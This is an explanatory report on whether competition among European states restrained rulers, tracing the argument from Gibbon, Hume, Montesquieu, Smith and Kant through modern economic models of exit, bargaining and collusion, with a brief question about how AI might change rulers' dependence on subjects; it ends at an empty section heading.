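# Does competition between states restrain tyranny? The European fragmentation thesis and its future under AI

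## What is the claim that rivalry between states restrains rulers?

The fragmentation thesis is the claim that Europe's lasting division among rival states restrained its rulers and so favoured liberty, innovation and growth. For example, if a prince starts seizing the stock of rich townsmen, a merchant can move his money and trade to another state two days' ride away, and the prince loses a taxpayer to a rival. In an empire with no neighbour worth fleeing to, the merchant can only hide what he owns, pay bribes or submit. Gibbon, Hume and Kant each made some version of this argument in the eighteenth century. Its defenders since then have held that many such departures, and rulers' fear of them, gradually made European government less arbitrary than government elsewhere.

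Fragmentation is the division of a region among many independent states, none of which can conquer the rest. Interstate competition is the rivalry between such states for territory, revenue, people and military strength, in peace as well as in war. Fragmentation does not guarantee the kind of competition that could restrain rulers. For example, lords in a divided region who send back one another's runaway peasants are not competing for peasants.

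### Exit, bargaining and selection

Defenders of the thesis often fail to distinguish three channels that need different evidence. One is exit, which means leaving a ruler's territory, moving one's wealth out of it, or threatening to do either. The threat probably restrains rulers more than actual departures do. If a prince lowers his demands in time, nobody leaves, so a count of emigrants would miss the cases in which exit worked best.

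The political scientist Gary Cox (2017), in *Political Institutions, Economic Liberty, and the Great Divergence*, worked out how competition between rulers limits tolls. A merchant chooses the route with the lowest total cost, counting transport, the toll, and the risk that the ruler will confiscate some of his goods. Suppose transport costs 5 per cent of the goods' price on one route and 8 per cent on another. If one ruler holds both routes, he can charge whatever toll brings in the most money. If a rival holds the more expensive route and is just as likely to confiscate, the ruler of the cheaper route can charge no more than the difference, 3 per cent, once the rival has cut his own toll to zero. If the rival then accepts a parliament that stops him from confiscating, and merchants value that safety at 1 per cent, the ruler of the cheaper route must lower his toll to 2 per cent, although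 nothing has changed in his own realm.

Something like this happened in the Alps late in the thirteenth century. The counts of Savoy tightened their hold on the passes, and the king of France annexed Champagne, whose fairs were Europe's leading market for textiles and spices. Both raised their fees, and the Venetians and Genoese improved their galleys and went to Bruges by sea. In 1295 and again in 1300 the count of Savoy lowered his tolls to win back their trade, but the sea route kept getting safer and faster, and by 1350 the fairs were effectively finished.

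Division could also raise a merchant's costs. Where several lords held parts of the same river, as the robber barons did on the Rhine, he had to pay each of them. Rival rulers restrain one another only if their subjects can choose between them. A nearby border also doesn't protect wealth that cannot move. France had many neighbours in 1451, but its king still exiled Jacques Coeur, perhaps the most successful entrepreneur of the fifteenth century, and confiscated his possessions, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2002) recalls in *The Enduring Riddle of the European Miracle*.

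Bargaining is an exchange in which subjects stay under a ruler and supply taxes, loans or military service he needs, and he concedes rights or a share in decisions. The economist Mark Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, traces this bargaining to the weakness of medieval kings. The Roman tax system had decayed in western Europe, so kings had little means of collecting revenue themselves and had to negotiate with their nobles. Over the centuries these negotiations helped to produce representative institutions, and they also benefited kings, who faced fewer revolts, coups and assassinations. Rivalry strengthens the subjects' position because a threatened king needs money and men quickly, and a subject who could take his money abroad can hold out for better terms. But a king strong enough to take what he needs has no reason to bargain, however many rivals he has.

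Selection is the process by which states with more competitive institutions survive, while less competitive ones lose their territory to rivals or copy them. It can work even if rulers never consider their subjects' happiness. In *Creative Destruction in the European State System*, the economists Schönholzer and Weese (2022) looked for selection by matching the boundary changes of all European states between 1000 and 1850 to city populations. A city that changed hands and then reverted to its old state temporarily lost around 11 per cent of its population, while one that stayed with its new state gained roughly as much and kept the gain. Switching raised the average quality of the states that ruled cities by about 9 per cent. Half of that increase came from better states taking cities from worse ones, and half came from new states tending to be better than those that disappeared.

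"Quality" in these figures means only that cities grew faster under a given state. The better states by this measure tended to have more active parliaments and to be better at raising taxes. Competition doesn't guarantee that the institutions that win cities are gentle. The conflict was also very destructive. In Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, an essay on the same research, Schönholzer accepts that any explanation of prosperity based on conflict needs a benefit large enough to outweigh the destruction.

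### Liberty, innovation and growth

Writers have used the thesis to explain why Europeans became freer, more inventive and richer. These outcomes may have a common cause, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and much of the best quantitative work concerns the size of cities.

Cox compared 1,033 Eurasian cities from 600 to 1800. Cities clearly grew in step with one another only in Western Europe, and only after the wave of parliaments and communes that began in the twelfth century. This pattern was strongest where political division and parliaments coincided. He reads it as a sign of "economic liberty", by which he means lighter tolls and fewer rules about where merchants could ship and what they could charge. That is a reasonable inference, since cities that trade freely should prosper together, but it is about trade and cannot show whether a ruler could jail a critic.

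De Long and Shleifer (1993) found in *Princes and Merchants* that European cities did well under merchant oligarchies and constitutional checks and badly under strong princes. For example, southern Italy fell behind the northern city-states after the Normans built the most centralized government in Europe there. This supports a link between limits on rulers and urban growth, but it doesn't show whether rivalry between states contributed to those limits.

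Some historians doubt even the link between past political liberties and high growth. Epstein (1994), in *Freedom and Growth*, argued that it was unproven and that civic liberties had sometimes caused economic decline. He also noted that economic historians had gone to great lengths to show that slavery and serfdom were efficient, yet blamed the backwardness of other countries on oppressive rule. If unfree labour can be productive, a state's wealth does not show that its people are free.

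### What counts as restraint

Limited government is rule in which law, courts or a representative assembly can stop the ruler from taking property or punishing at will. State capacity is a state's ability to raise taxes, keep order and carry out its decisions. England had more of both after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the account by Douglass North and Barry Weingast that Epstein retells, Parliament gained firm control over taxation and the right to audit the government's books. By 1720 the public debt was more than fifty times its 1688 level, yet interest rates had fallen because lenders now expected the state to pay them back. Losing the power to seize money thus allowed the Crown to borrow far more and spend it on war. Koyama notes that scholars still disagree over whether growth came from limiting the state's arbitrary power or from using it.

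Limited government and state capacity are both distinct from democracy, in which the adult population can choose and remove its government. Eighteenth-century England, for example, had a powerful parliament but a small electorate. Epstein adds that secure property is not a measure of freedom. A ruler might repay his bankers and still imprison dissenters. Epstein also says that democracies do not necessarily protect property better than other regimes.

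The liberty that rivalry produces may not extend to everyone. For much of the Middle Ages and the early modern period, people used "freedom" to mean privilege. Townsmen won a special law for themselves, often by usurping a lord's powers, and so marked off everyone outside the walls as unfree. Epstein describes how towns then used their liberties to extract monopoly profits from the countryside and to ban village industries that competed with their own. Exit and bargaining give leverage to people who can leave or who hold something a ruler needs, so a sensible prince will make concessions to them in particular. A charter for foreign merchants is evidence that rivalry restrained a ruler, but the peasants on his estates may have gained nothing from it. Rights for all require a further step, by which a privilege spreads to people who could not have extracted it for themselves.

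### Jones, Baechler and Mokyr

The best-known modern statement of the thesis is *The European Miracle* (1981) by the economic historian Eric Jones. Jones attributed the start of sustained growth in Europe, rather than in the great Asian empires that had long been ahead in technology, largely to a system of middling states that shared a culture and competed with one another. Bentley's *The European Miracle, Growth Recurring* summarizes his claim as saying that European states did not necessarily promote growth but refrained from stifling it. In a passage quoted by the libertarian Mises Institute, Jones says that competition curbed the worst arbitrariness of European princes, though with many exceptions. This is a more modest claim than that competition made Europe free. In this report's terms, he relied mainly on exit, with some selection by imitation, since good practices could spread as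 people moved between states. The economist Cem Karayalçin (2004), who later turned the argument into a formal model, describes its core as political competition for a mobile tax base.

The other half of Jones's comparison, the predatory empire, is less convincing. He called the Ottoman Empire a "plunder machine", but Mokyr notes that taxation in China before 1800 was relatively light and that officials deliberately kept it from interfering with internal trade. An emperor without equal rivals may be free to plunder but have less to spend the money on.

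Ten years before Jones, the French historical sociologist Jean Baechler had put the case more boldly in *Les origines du capitalisme* (1971). "The expansion of capitalism owes its origins and raison d'être to political anarchy," he wrote, a line the Mises Institute's *Political Anarchy Is How the West Got Rich* reprints with approval. By anarchy he meant that no one ruled the whole of Europe. He thought the decisive fact was that no empire reunited the continent after Rome, because this made it imprudent for a prince with competitors to seize property. *Jean Baechler (1937–)*, an online profile, praises the argument but objects that Baechler left out war and never explained why a stable system of states lasted in Western Europe but not in India or China.

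Mokyr's version is mainly about innovation. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, he argues that rulers who clamped down on original thought lost their cleverest subjects to other states, and that authorities who wanted to suppress an idea could not coordinate. Galileo's *Discorsi* was published in Leiden in 1638, beyond the reach of the Italian ban. Spinoza's publisher printed the *Tractatus* in Amsterdam but put Hamburg on the title page to mislead the censors, which suggests that the tolerant states were not very tolerant and that confusion between jurisdictions also helped. In a passage reproduced on the website The Roots of Progress, Mokyr writes that the persecutors could not even agree on who the heretics were.

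Mokyr holds that fragmentation was not enough on its own. The Indian subcontinent and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so, but none of them industrialized first. He explains the difference by the size of the market for ideas. A book on astronomy takes the same work to write whether it finds fifty readers or five thousand, so a thinker confined to one small state has little reason to write it. European scholars had a larger market because they shared Latin, a classical inheritance and the Church, and later the printing press and better postal services. They could write for the whole continent, and no single ruler controlled it. On this account, political division helped because Europe was also culturally united.

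It is less clear how much this contributed to growth, or to liberty for ordinary people. Mokyr concedes that few eighteenth-century inventions came purely from science. The people whose movements he follows, such as Erasmus, were famous and had admirers abroad, so they were about as mobile as anyone in Europe could be.

### The doubt about coercion

The main objection to the thesis is that rivalry also rewards coercion. A ruler who fears his neighbours can offer his subjects rights in return for their service, or he can conscript them, tax them harder and treat complaint as treason. According to Koyama's figures, England and France each had about 2 per cent of their population under arms in 1695, while Prussia had 4 per cent in 1750 and Sweden 8.5 per cent in 1707. Qing China, the usual example of an empire without equal rivals, had about 0.5 per cent in 1700. Historians describe Prussia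 and Sweden as effectively garrison states. Sweden could not sustain the effort and its military power collapsed, but Prussia survived and became a great power, so competition did not reliably eliminate the harsher state. Rivals could also abuse a population whose own ruler had shown restraint. Mokyr notes that invading mercenaries repeatedly laid waste to the rich southern Netherlands after 1570.

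So the same pressure from rival states could lead to parliamentary government in one country and a militarized state in another. Koyama finds the case for fragmentation fairly persuasive but admits that nobody yet knows "how much it mattered".

In all of these arguments, rulers restrain themselves because they need people as taxpayers, lenders, inventors or soldiers. If AI and robots supplied most of the wealth and military force that states need to compete, would rivalry still give rulers a reason to treat their subjects well?

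## Why did Enlightenment writers think a divided Europe was freer?

Eighteenth-century writers who thought division made Europe freer gave different explanations of what restrained rulers. Some pointed to subjects' ability to flee or send their money abroad, others to the small size of European states or to the weakness that kings would bring on themselves by impoverishing their people. Most made the argument in a few sentences of a work about something else, such as the fall of Rome or the taxation of capital, and none tested it systematically.

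### People and property that can leave

The most famous version of the argument comes from the English historian Edward Gibbon (1776), in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire*, the third chapter of his *Decline and Fall*. Gibbon argues that the Romans were more wretched under their tyrants than other peoples were under theirs because they remembered having been free and could not escape. Beyond the frontier, a senator who had angered the emperor would find only ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he did not know, or client kings who would send him back to please Rome. Gibbon calls the world a "safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. In modern Europe, a man who angered his ruler could cross a border and find a refuge, a new fortune, the freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge.

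This argument depends on people being able to leave, but Gibbon adds pressures on rulers that work even if nobody does. A modern tyrant sees how other kings behave, dreads their censure, hears his allies' advice and worries about his enemies. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* (1781), Gibbon reduced these pressures to "fear and shame". Louis XVI's reaction to the same passage suggests how shame might cross a border. Gibbon had imagined feeble rulers like the late Roman emperors Arcadius and Honorius slumbering on "the thrones of the House of Bourbon". Louis, who read English books, thought Gibbon was comparing him to them and complained to a prince, who told Gibbon. The king could have had a Parisian author locked up, but Gibbon was out of his reach. Even so, later editions have "the thrones of the South" instead.

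Gibbon called rivalry between states a "gentle restraint" on a tyrant who has met no resistance from his own conscience or his subjects, but he did not claim that it makes a people free. He opens the chapter by claiming that only an armed nobility and stubborn commons, who own property and meet in assemblies, can preserve a free constitution. He even thought mankind had been happiest under a universal empire, from the death of Domitian in 96 to the accession of Commodus in 180. But that happiness depended on the character of one man, and sooner or later a bad one would inherit the same absolute power.

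Division spreads the risk of a bad ruler. Gibbon counted twelve powerful kingdoms, three respectable republics and many smaller states in Europe, and reasoned that so many rulers gave more chances of an able one. This benefit doesn't depend on competition between states. But more rulers also means more chances of a bad one, and a bad king's subjects gain little from a good king in a neighboring country unless they can move there or their own king feels some pressure to imitate him.

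The French jurist Montesquieu had already made a similar argument about property. In book XXI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he describes how medieval kings tortured Jews for their money. King John of England had seven of one man's teeth pulled out, one a day, and on the eighth day the man paid ten thousand marks of silver. According to Montesquieu, the Jews responded by inventing the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another place. A merchant who held his wealth in these bills could send it abroad unnoticed, so the king had nothing to seize. Montesquieu argued that this forced princes to govern more prudently than they had intended, because they now lost more from the damage to trade than they gained from a sudden confiscation. Historians have since dismissed the story of the invention as a legend, but the argument depends only on merchants having such bills, whoever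 invented them.

Montesquieu also knew that a despot could close this way out. In book XXII he reports that the Russian empress expelled the Jews in the 1740s for sending abroad the money of people she had banished to Siberia. Her subjects could neither leave nor export their goods without permission. He thought Russia could not develop much commerce under these restrictions, but the empress evidently preferred to keep them.

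Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that capital is harder to tax than land. Land is visible and cannot move, but the owner of capital, which Smith called "stock", is a citizen of the world. To tax him accurately, officials would have to pry into his affairs, and he would probably leave for a country where he could do business or enjoy his fortune in peace. The industry his capital supported would then stop, and rents and wages would fall along with profits, so the sovereign would lose far more than the tax on one man. Governments had therefore settled for loose estimates of what people owned. In Hamburg, each citizen put a quarter of one per cent of his wealth into a public chest every year, on oath, and nobody checked the amount.

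Smith's point is narrower than Montesquieu's. By his argument, a ruler has a reason not to inspect a merchant's books, but no reason to accept a parliament, and people who have only their labour gain no protection. Elsewhere in the book, Smith remarks that a man is the hardest kind of luggage to transport, since workers in Britain did not move even when wages differed widely between places a few miles apart.

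The economist Albert Hirschman revived these passages in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) and in an essay the following year, *Exit, Voice, and the State*. He showed that eighteenth-century writers had recommended commerce partly because they expected it to restrain princes, a political argument that later economists forgot. But he also saw that owners of movable wealth can punish any policy they dislike, good or bad. In the twentieth century, capital often fled poor countries when their governments attempted overdue social reforms. Owners who can easily leave also have less reason to press for better government. The mobility of capital therefore restrains government in general, threatening an elected parliament that wants to tax a banker much as it threatens a duke who wants to rob him.

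### Small states and borrowed laws

In his 1742 essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nothing favours learning more than neighbouring, independent states that trade with each other. He thought their efforts to outdo one another helped, but he put more weight on how small territories limit both power and authority.

Hume used "power" to mean what a ruler can do to his subjects. He argued that in a large state, the ruler can oppress one distant province at a time without the majority noticing. Even if every province is discontented, none knows what the others will do, so each is afraid to rebel first. People who rarely see their king also tend to revere him. In a small state, everyone hears of an outrage immediately, and the subjects know their ruler too well to worship him.

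This argument depends on revolt rather than exit, bargaining or selection, so it would apply equally to a small island with no neighbours. It also fits the great European monarchies badly, since France had more than twenty million people. Moreover, distance hinders a mob as much as it hinders a justified rebellion. Ten years later, in *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth*, Hume argued that a large republic would be harder to found than a small one but easier to keep steady, because its distant parts could not readily combine in a faction.

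Hume used "authority" to mean the hold of a famous name over people's minds. The French were strongly attached to Descartes's philosophy, and other nations discovered its weak points. Newton's theory likewise got its most severe scrutiny from foreigners. Hume wrote that when the Catholic Church was in effect one large state across Europe, the schools admitted only Aristotle's philosophy. Mokyr's market for ideas is recognizably descended from this argument, but Mokyr follows thinkers who escaped their persecutors, while Hume was more interested in foreign readers, who had no national pride invested in a bad theory.

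Hume also believed that only free states could have invented the rule of general laws, but that monarchies could copy it. In what he called a civilized monarchy, only custom, example and his own interest restrain the prince, but his ministers must obey the law and his subjects' property is reasonably safe. Hume thought this was a tolerable way to live. So in his account, having free neighbors could make an absolute monarchy more orderly without making it free.

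### What a threatened king needs

Montesquieu makes the harsher form of the selection argument in book XVII of *The Spirit of the Laws*. He argues that Asia has always had great empires because of its wide plains, and that these empires would break apart under anything milder than despotism. In his view, mountains and seas divide Europe into states of moderate size, which can be ruled by law and still hold together. A European state that gave up the rule of law would decay and become inferior to its neighbours.

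Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that competition between states would gradually weaken tyranny. In his eighth thesis, he says states have become so dependent on one another that none can neglect its culture without losing influence. A ruler who infringes civic freedom harms every trade, especially commerce, and so reduces the state's power abroad. A ruler who stops people from seeking their own welfare in their own way weakens the whole state. Kant therefore expected rulers to remove restrictions step by step and eventually allow general religious freedom.

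Kant's argument does not require anyone to flee. A subject who stays at home but trades less and invents less still weakens the king, so in principle the argument could protect people who are not protected by the option to leave. But it depends on free people being more productive than unfree ones, which is not always true, as Epstein's remark about slavery and serfdom suggests. It also depends on rulers understanding their own interest, a condition Kant states himself. In Kant's account, monarchs remove the barriers themselves as they gradually become enlightened, without bargaining with their subjects. The political theorist Ypi (2014), in *Commerce and Colonialism in Kant’s Philosophy of History*, calls the argument elitist because it gives monarchs this role.

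Two years later, in *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, Kant went further and wrote that the danger of war was the only thing that still moderated despotism. He argued that a state needs wealth to be powerful, and that without freedom there is no industry to produce that wealth. A poor nation must instead rely on its people to willingly help preserve the state, which they will do only if they feel free. This comes closer to bargaining, since the ruler must give his subjects something in return for their cooperation.

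Kant supported the claim with a largely imaginary prehistory, which VoegelinView's *Kant’s Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* retells. In this account, herdsmen constantly threatened early farmers, whose rulers depended on the people as long as they faced war. Then the luxury of the cities attracted the herdsmen, the threat subsided, and "all liberty" ended. Kant's modern example was China, where he wrote that no trace of freedom remained because the country had no powerful enemy to fear.

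Hume had started from the same fact about China and reached the opposite conclusion. In a footnote, he asked how the Chinese could be so prosperous and well governed under a monarch. He answered that their only neighbours were the Tartars, and that the wall and China's larger population made them feel fairly safe. They had therefore neglected their army, leaving a poor militia that could never put down a general insurrection in so populous a country. Because the people in effect held military power, the emperor had to put his governors under general laws to prevent rebellions. Hume thought such a monarchy might be the best of all governments if it could defend itself.

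Kant and Hume both knew little about China, but their disagreement matters more than that. Kant thought that a king who prepares for war comes to depend on his subjects, while Hume's footnote suggests that he acquires an army he can use against them. Which of them is right probably depends on who the soldiers are and who pays them. If a king already has a loyal professional army and the revenue to maintain it, a foreign threat mainly gives him a good excuse to keep both. Later, this report covers what rivalry actually did in China.

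### What the writers took for granted

Gibbon's argument required the states of Europe to resemble one another in religion, language and manners, a condition his admirers tend to skip. An exile can make a new fortune only where people understand him and have a use for what he knows. A Roman senator could flee to the barbarians, but he could not live among them as anything like a senator.

The host state must also be willing to keep a fugitive. Gibbon's client kings ruled separate states, but they would have traded a fugitive for the emperor's favour. A Europe of nominally independent states under one dominant power would offer no better refuge. A later section covers how readily European rulers took in one another's refugees. Kant's experience shows the limits of exit even for a famous man. In 1794 he wrote an essay on religion and the universities for a journal in Göttingen, which was ruled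 by the king of Britain and outside the Prussian censor's authority. He then decided not to publish it, and it appeared only in 1798, after the Prussian king had died. Kant could easily have sent the manuscript across the border, but he was seventy and lived in Königsberg, under Prussian rule.

Rivalry between states can restrain rulers only while the rivals survive, and Europe's balance of power was less secure than Gibbon supposed. He described Europe's wars as "temperate and undecisive contests" that kept its armies in practice. He published this nine years after Russia, Prussia and Austria had each taken a piece of Poland. By 1795 they had taken the rest, although the Polish nobility had limited its king's power about as tightly as any in Europe. Within another two decades, Napoleon had conquered much of the continent.

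Gibbon had a further reason for optimism. He argued that no barbarian could now conquer Europe without mastering its military science, and that progress in that science always brought a proportionate improvement in civil government, as in Russia. But Hume had heard that Peter the Great, though he loved European arts, admired the summary justice of the Turks, whose judges followed no fixed forms or laws. Hume thought this taste would have frustrated Peter's other plans for his people. Russia became a great power while most of its peasants remained serfs, so a ruler could evidently adopt Europe's military science without its laws, at least for a century or so.

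### Asia, serfs and the enslaved

These writers' arguments all depended on a contrast with an unfree Asia, a region they knew little about. Gibbon tells of a Persian nobleman who checked that his head was still on his shoulders whenever he left the sultan's presence. He then asserts that the man's language had no words for any government except absolute monarchy, and that the East had never had any other kind. He contradicted this in a later volume. Liberty Matters' *Gibbon and Freedom* quotes a passage in which he calls the Arab "personally free" and describes Arabian princes who convened assemblies of the people. Montesquieu's argument from geography has a similar weakness, since India was divided for much of its history. The writers had mostly assumed the difference they set out to explain, though Europeans may still have been freer than other peoples.

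They also wrote about a small part of Europe's own population. The people who escape or profit in their examples are courtiers, merchants and philosophers. A serf in Prussia or Russia needed his lord's permission to leave the estate and had little wealth to move abroad by bill of exchange.

Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that slaves were better off under an arbitrary government than under a free one, which counts against any simple link between limited government and liberty. In a colony with an elected assembly, slave owners sat in the assembly or voted for its members, so a magistrate hardly dared to interfere with how they treated their slaves. Under an absolute king, a magistrate could intervene to protect the slave. If Smith was right, the limits on government that protected a planter from his ruler also protected his power over his slaves.

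The restraints that European rulers placed on one another did not extend overseas. Gibbon called the "savage nations of the globe" the common enemies of civilized society. If a new conqueror ever overran Europe, he expected its survivors to sail to America, where about six million people of European descent already lived. He did not mention the Indigenous peoples whose land it was. Kant wrote in 1784 that Europe would "probably give law, eventually", to the other continents. According to Ypi, he had earlier approved of European attempts to dominate the world and believed that other peoples could not rule themselves. But by 1795, in *On Perpetual Peace*, he condemned European conquests abroad and described the sugar islands of the Caribbean as the seat of the cruellest slavery. European states competed for those islands, but the people who worked on them gained no bargaining power from that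 competition.

### Why Kant wanted the rivalry to end

Kant made the strongest claim that the danger of war promoted freedom, but he did not think a people could become fully free while that danger lasted. In the seventh thesis of his 1784 essay, he wrote that states waste their strength on armaments, the devastation of war and constant readiness for it, and so "stunt the full development of human nature". The rulers of his day had no money left for public education because they had committed it all to future wars. He asked only that they not obstruct their peoples' own weak and slow efforts to educate themselves.

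His later work *On Perpetual Peace* adds two complaints. He argued that standing armies eventually cost so much that peace becomes more oppressive than a short war, which tempts a state to attack to be rid of the burden. He also objected to princes who hired out their troops to fight another state's enemies, because they were using up their subjects like objects. Such a prince needed soldiers, but he needed them as goods to sell, so they had no power over him.

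Kant concluded that no state could perfect its own constitution until states had lawful relations with one another. He expected repeated wars to exhaust them until they formed a league in which even the smallest could count on justice. He thought some opposition between states was healthy so long as law kept it in balance, and he did not want a single world monarchy. In *Kant's theory of peace*, Kleingeld describes Kant's mature view that peace requires republican government at home, a voluntary league of states, and respect for the human rights of foreigners as well as citizens.

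As VoegelinView points out, Kant wrote in 1786 that perpetual peace would benefit mankind only once culture was perfect. Until then, he feared, people who no longer had to prepare for war would sink into the servitude he had described in his account of prehistory. By his reasoning, if the danger of war disappears before subjects have laws and assemblies that can restrain their ruler, the ruler no longer has a reason to grant them any.

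## Under what conditions should rivalry restrain a ruler?

Kant and Hume disagreed about whether the danger of war makes a king depend on his subjects or arms him against them. Either can happen, depending on details that eighteenth-century writers left vague, such as whether a subject can withhold what the king needs and whether a neighbouring king would take that subject in. Economists and political scientists have had to spell out these details to build simple models of exit, bargaining and selection. The models leave out a great deal, but they yield predictions that evidence could contradict.

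### What a ruler can take from people who may leave

Suppose a ruler takes a share t of everything his subjects produce. His tax base, the people and wealth within his reach, would be 100 if he took nothing, and it shrinks to 100 × (1 − t)^e at a tax of t. The exponent e measures how readily people and capital leave. A tax of 10 per cent shrinks the base by about 3 per cent if e is 0.25, 10 per cent if e is 1, and 34 per cent if e is 4.

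The ruler's revenue is the tax rate, t, times the tax base, 100(1 − t)^e. When he raises the rate, he collects more from everyone who stays but loses what he collected from those who leave. Revenue peaks where these two effects cancel. The derivative of t(1 − t)^e is (1 − t)^e − et(1 − t)^(e−1). Setting it to zero gives 1 − t = et, so the ruler's best rate is t = 1/(1 + e).

| e | Rate that raises most revenue | Base that remains | Revenue |
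| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 80% | 67 | 53 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 20% | 41 | 8 |

The same greedy ruler will therefore take four fifths from people who can hardly move and one fifth from people who move easily. If he can tell the two groups apart, he will apply both rates at the same time.

The exponent e reflects more than emigration. People also respond to heavy taxes by hiding grain, working less or fleeing to the hills, so even an emperor without rivals faces some limit. Rivalry restrains a ruler only to the extent that it raises e above what it would be without rivals. The formula also counts only revenue, so a ruler following it has no reason to spare a critic who pays little tax, unless jailing him would frighten away people who pay more.

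Restraint also depends on time, because few merchants can sell up and leave within a year, but many can within ten. Suppose that e is 0.25 in the first year and 4 in every later year, and that the ruler must choose one rate and keep it. At 80 per cent he collects 53 in the first year and almost nothing afterwards, because nearly everyone has left. At 20 per cent he collects 19 in the first year and 8 in each later year, and his total revenue does not overtake the total from the 80 per cent rate until the sixth year. A king who may lose his throne within the year therefore has good reason to choose 80 per cent. Rivalry restrains a ruler by giving his subjects somewhere to go, but it can also undo that restraint, because the threat of conquest may stop him from caring what happens after they leave.

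### How rulers make leaving harder

A ruler can lower e. Cutting it from 4 to 1 would raise his revenue from 8 to 25, and he could spend two thirds of that 25 on border guards without being worse off. He can close his borders to people and goods, as the Russian empress did in Montesquieu's account, or bind workers to the land, as rulers and lords did in much of eastern Europe. He can do both alone, but he has to pay for the policing. He can also agree with his neighbours to return each other's fugitives. This may be much cheaper, but it works only if his rivals cooperate.

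*Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) models when rivals would cooperate in this way. In the model, two rulers sit at opposite ends of a line, with people living all along it. Each ruler sells "governance", a package of protection, courts and other services, and can charge a different price in each place. Governance costs more to supply to people farther away. People don't move, but they choose which ruler to pay.

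Suppose governance is worth 10 to a border town, and supplying it would cost the nearer ruler 4 and the farther one 7. The farther ruler would accept any price down to 7, so the nearer one can charge no more than 7, which leaves the town a benefit of 3. In an interior village, where the rival's cost would be 12, the nearer ruler can charge the full 10. Competition helps only people whom a rival could govern at a profit. If this is right, border regions should have lighter taxes and more privileges than the heartland of the same state, and historians can check whether they did.

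The two rulers would both earn more if they drew a line and stayed behind it, since each could then charge 10 everywhere on his own side. Acharya and Lee argue that the modern system of territorial borders began as a cartel of this kind. Either ruler could break the cartel by selling protection across the line. He would gain extra revenue for one year, and then the other ruler would go back to competing permanently. The gain from a year of cheating equals what the other ruler loses in each year of competition. If both rulers lose the same amount from competition, each will keep the agreement as long as he values next year's revenue at least half as much as this year's. If one loses three times as much as the other, the ruler who loses less is more tempted to cheat, and he will keep the agreement only if he values next year's revenue at least three quarters as much as this year's.

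A ruler who thinks about later years therefore spares subjects who might leave, but he is also better at keeping an agreement with other rulers that takes away that choice. The threat of exit is most likely to restrain rulers where they are patient but something else, such as very unequal gains, prevents them from colluding. In an extension of the model, a larger number of states can make collusion easier, because a ruler who betrays one neighbour may lose the cooperation of the others.

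England and Scotland colluded in this way even though they were often at war. In 1336 English tax collectors reported that they could not enter Hexhamshire, a privileged district near the border, because the king's writs had no force there. In 1528 the Armstrongs, a family based on land that both kingdoms claimed, kept 3,000 armed men, stole cattle on each side of the border and sold them on the other. The two crowns had enforced a shared border law since the 1340s, with juries that were half English and half Scottish. In 1552 each crown appointed two commissioners to divide the disputed land, with the French ambassador as arbiter. According to an English letter, the plan was more likely to succeed the less the borderers knew of it. Over the following decades both governments broke the power of the border lords, and England abolished Hexhamshire as a separate jurisdiction in 1572.

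This is good evidence that enemies can cooperate against their own subjects, but the last stage fits the theory less well because the two countries no longer had rival rulers. The joint commission disarmed the border families and executed hundreds of bandits after 1603, when James VI and I ruled both countries. Competition had also protected some raiders. In 1551 the Scottish council complained that men from the disputed land plundered the poor day and night. Governments often make such complaints when they want more power, but a farmer who had lost his cattle to the Armstrongs may well have welcomed the cartel.

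Even when exit restrains a ruler, it may leave subjects without any rights. In the model in *Interstate Competition and Political Stability*, rulers provide public services to stop labour and capital from leaving. Citizens then have less reason to fight for democracy, and rulers have less reason to resist it, so political systems change less in either direction. A test on countries since the Second World War found that their level of democracy changed less often when their neighbours were open to foreign finance. Open neighbours may be stable for other reasons, and open financial markets help people with money far more than people who want to emigrate. Still, the model suggests that people who rely on exit for protection have none left if the border closes.

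### What a ruler concedes to people who can say no

Subjects who stay can get something more durable by bargaining. *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) models a government that needs revenue and can let taxpayers influence its policies so that they pay more willingly. Taxpayers whose assets are easier to move get better terms. Bates and Lien had in mind the rise of parliaments in western Europe, but the logic is general.

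Suppose a king is deciding whether to join a war that would disrupt the wool trade. The wool merchants oppose the war and the landowners want it. Each group owns property worth 1,000, which he taxes at 10 per cent. If he goes to war, the merchants will hide half their stock or ship it abroad, and he will lose 50 in tax. If he stays out, the landowners will be furious, but they can't hide or move their land, so he will still collect their tax. He therefore stays out. He would make the same decision if the landowners paid three times as much tax as the merchants, because a group's influence depends on how much its payments change with his policy and hardly at all on their size.

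Bates and Lien present this theory as an account of how particular groups of property owners can gain control of policy, not of how the public gains a voice. They mean it to explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins. Hirschman had a similar worry about movable capital.

Mobility can't be the whole explanation, though. Medieval kings bargained with nobles whose wealth was mostly land, which can't be moved, because those nobles had castles and armed followers. Bargaining therefore requires the ability to withhold something, and an owner who can't move his wealth may still be able to fight, evade or refuse to cooperate. A pikeman who can go home when his contract ends may bargain for his pay, while an equally useful conscript under guard may get nothing. If the bargaining channel works this way, concessions should come when a ruler urgently needs something and should go to the people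 who can deny it to him.

The ruler also has to make people believe his promises. A king at war will promise almost anything for a loan, but once he has spent the money he would rather not repay it, and his lenders know this. If they think there is a one in three chance that he will default, they must be promised 150 for every 100 they lend to break even. If the chance is one in fifty, about 102 is enough. A king who could bind himself to repay would therefore save a great deal of money, but his word alone cannot bind him, because his reasons for breaking it arise after he has received the loan.

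An assembly that controls taxes can make a king's promise to repay his lenders credible, because it can refuse him money the year after he cheats them. It also brings his creditors and taxpayers together. Without it, he could cheat one banker and borrow from another, who might benefit from a competitor's ruin. Courts can also help make the promise credible if the king cannot dismiss the judges. North and Weingast used these constraints to explain why the English Crown could borrow cheaply after 1688.

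A ruler who has to borrow every year may keep his word without any such institution, because he wants to borrow again. That incentive weakens when the war ends, or when he is so close to defeat that next year's loan hardly matters to him. A good test of the bargaining theory is therefore whether wartime concessions lasted once peace returned. An assembly that still met and could still refuse taxes limited the ruler, but only as long as he needed those taxes.

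### Which states survive

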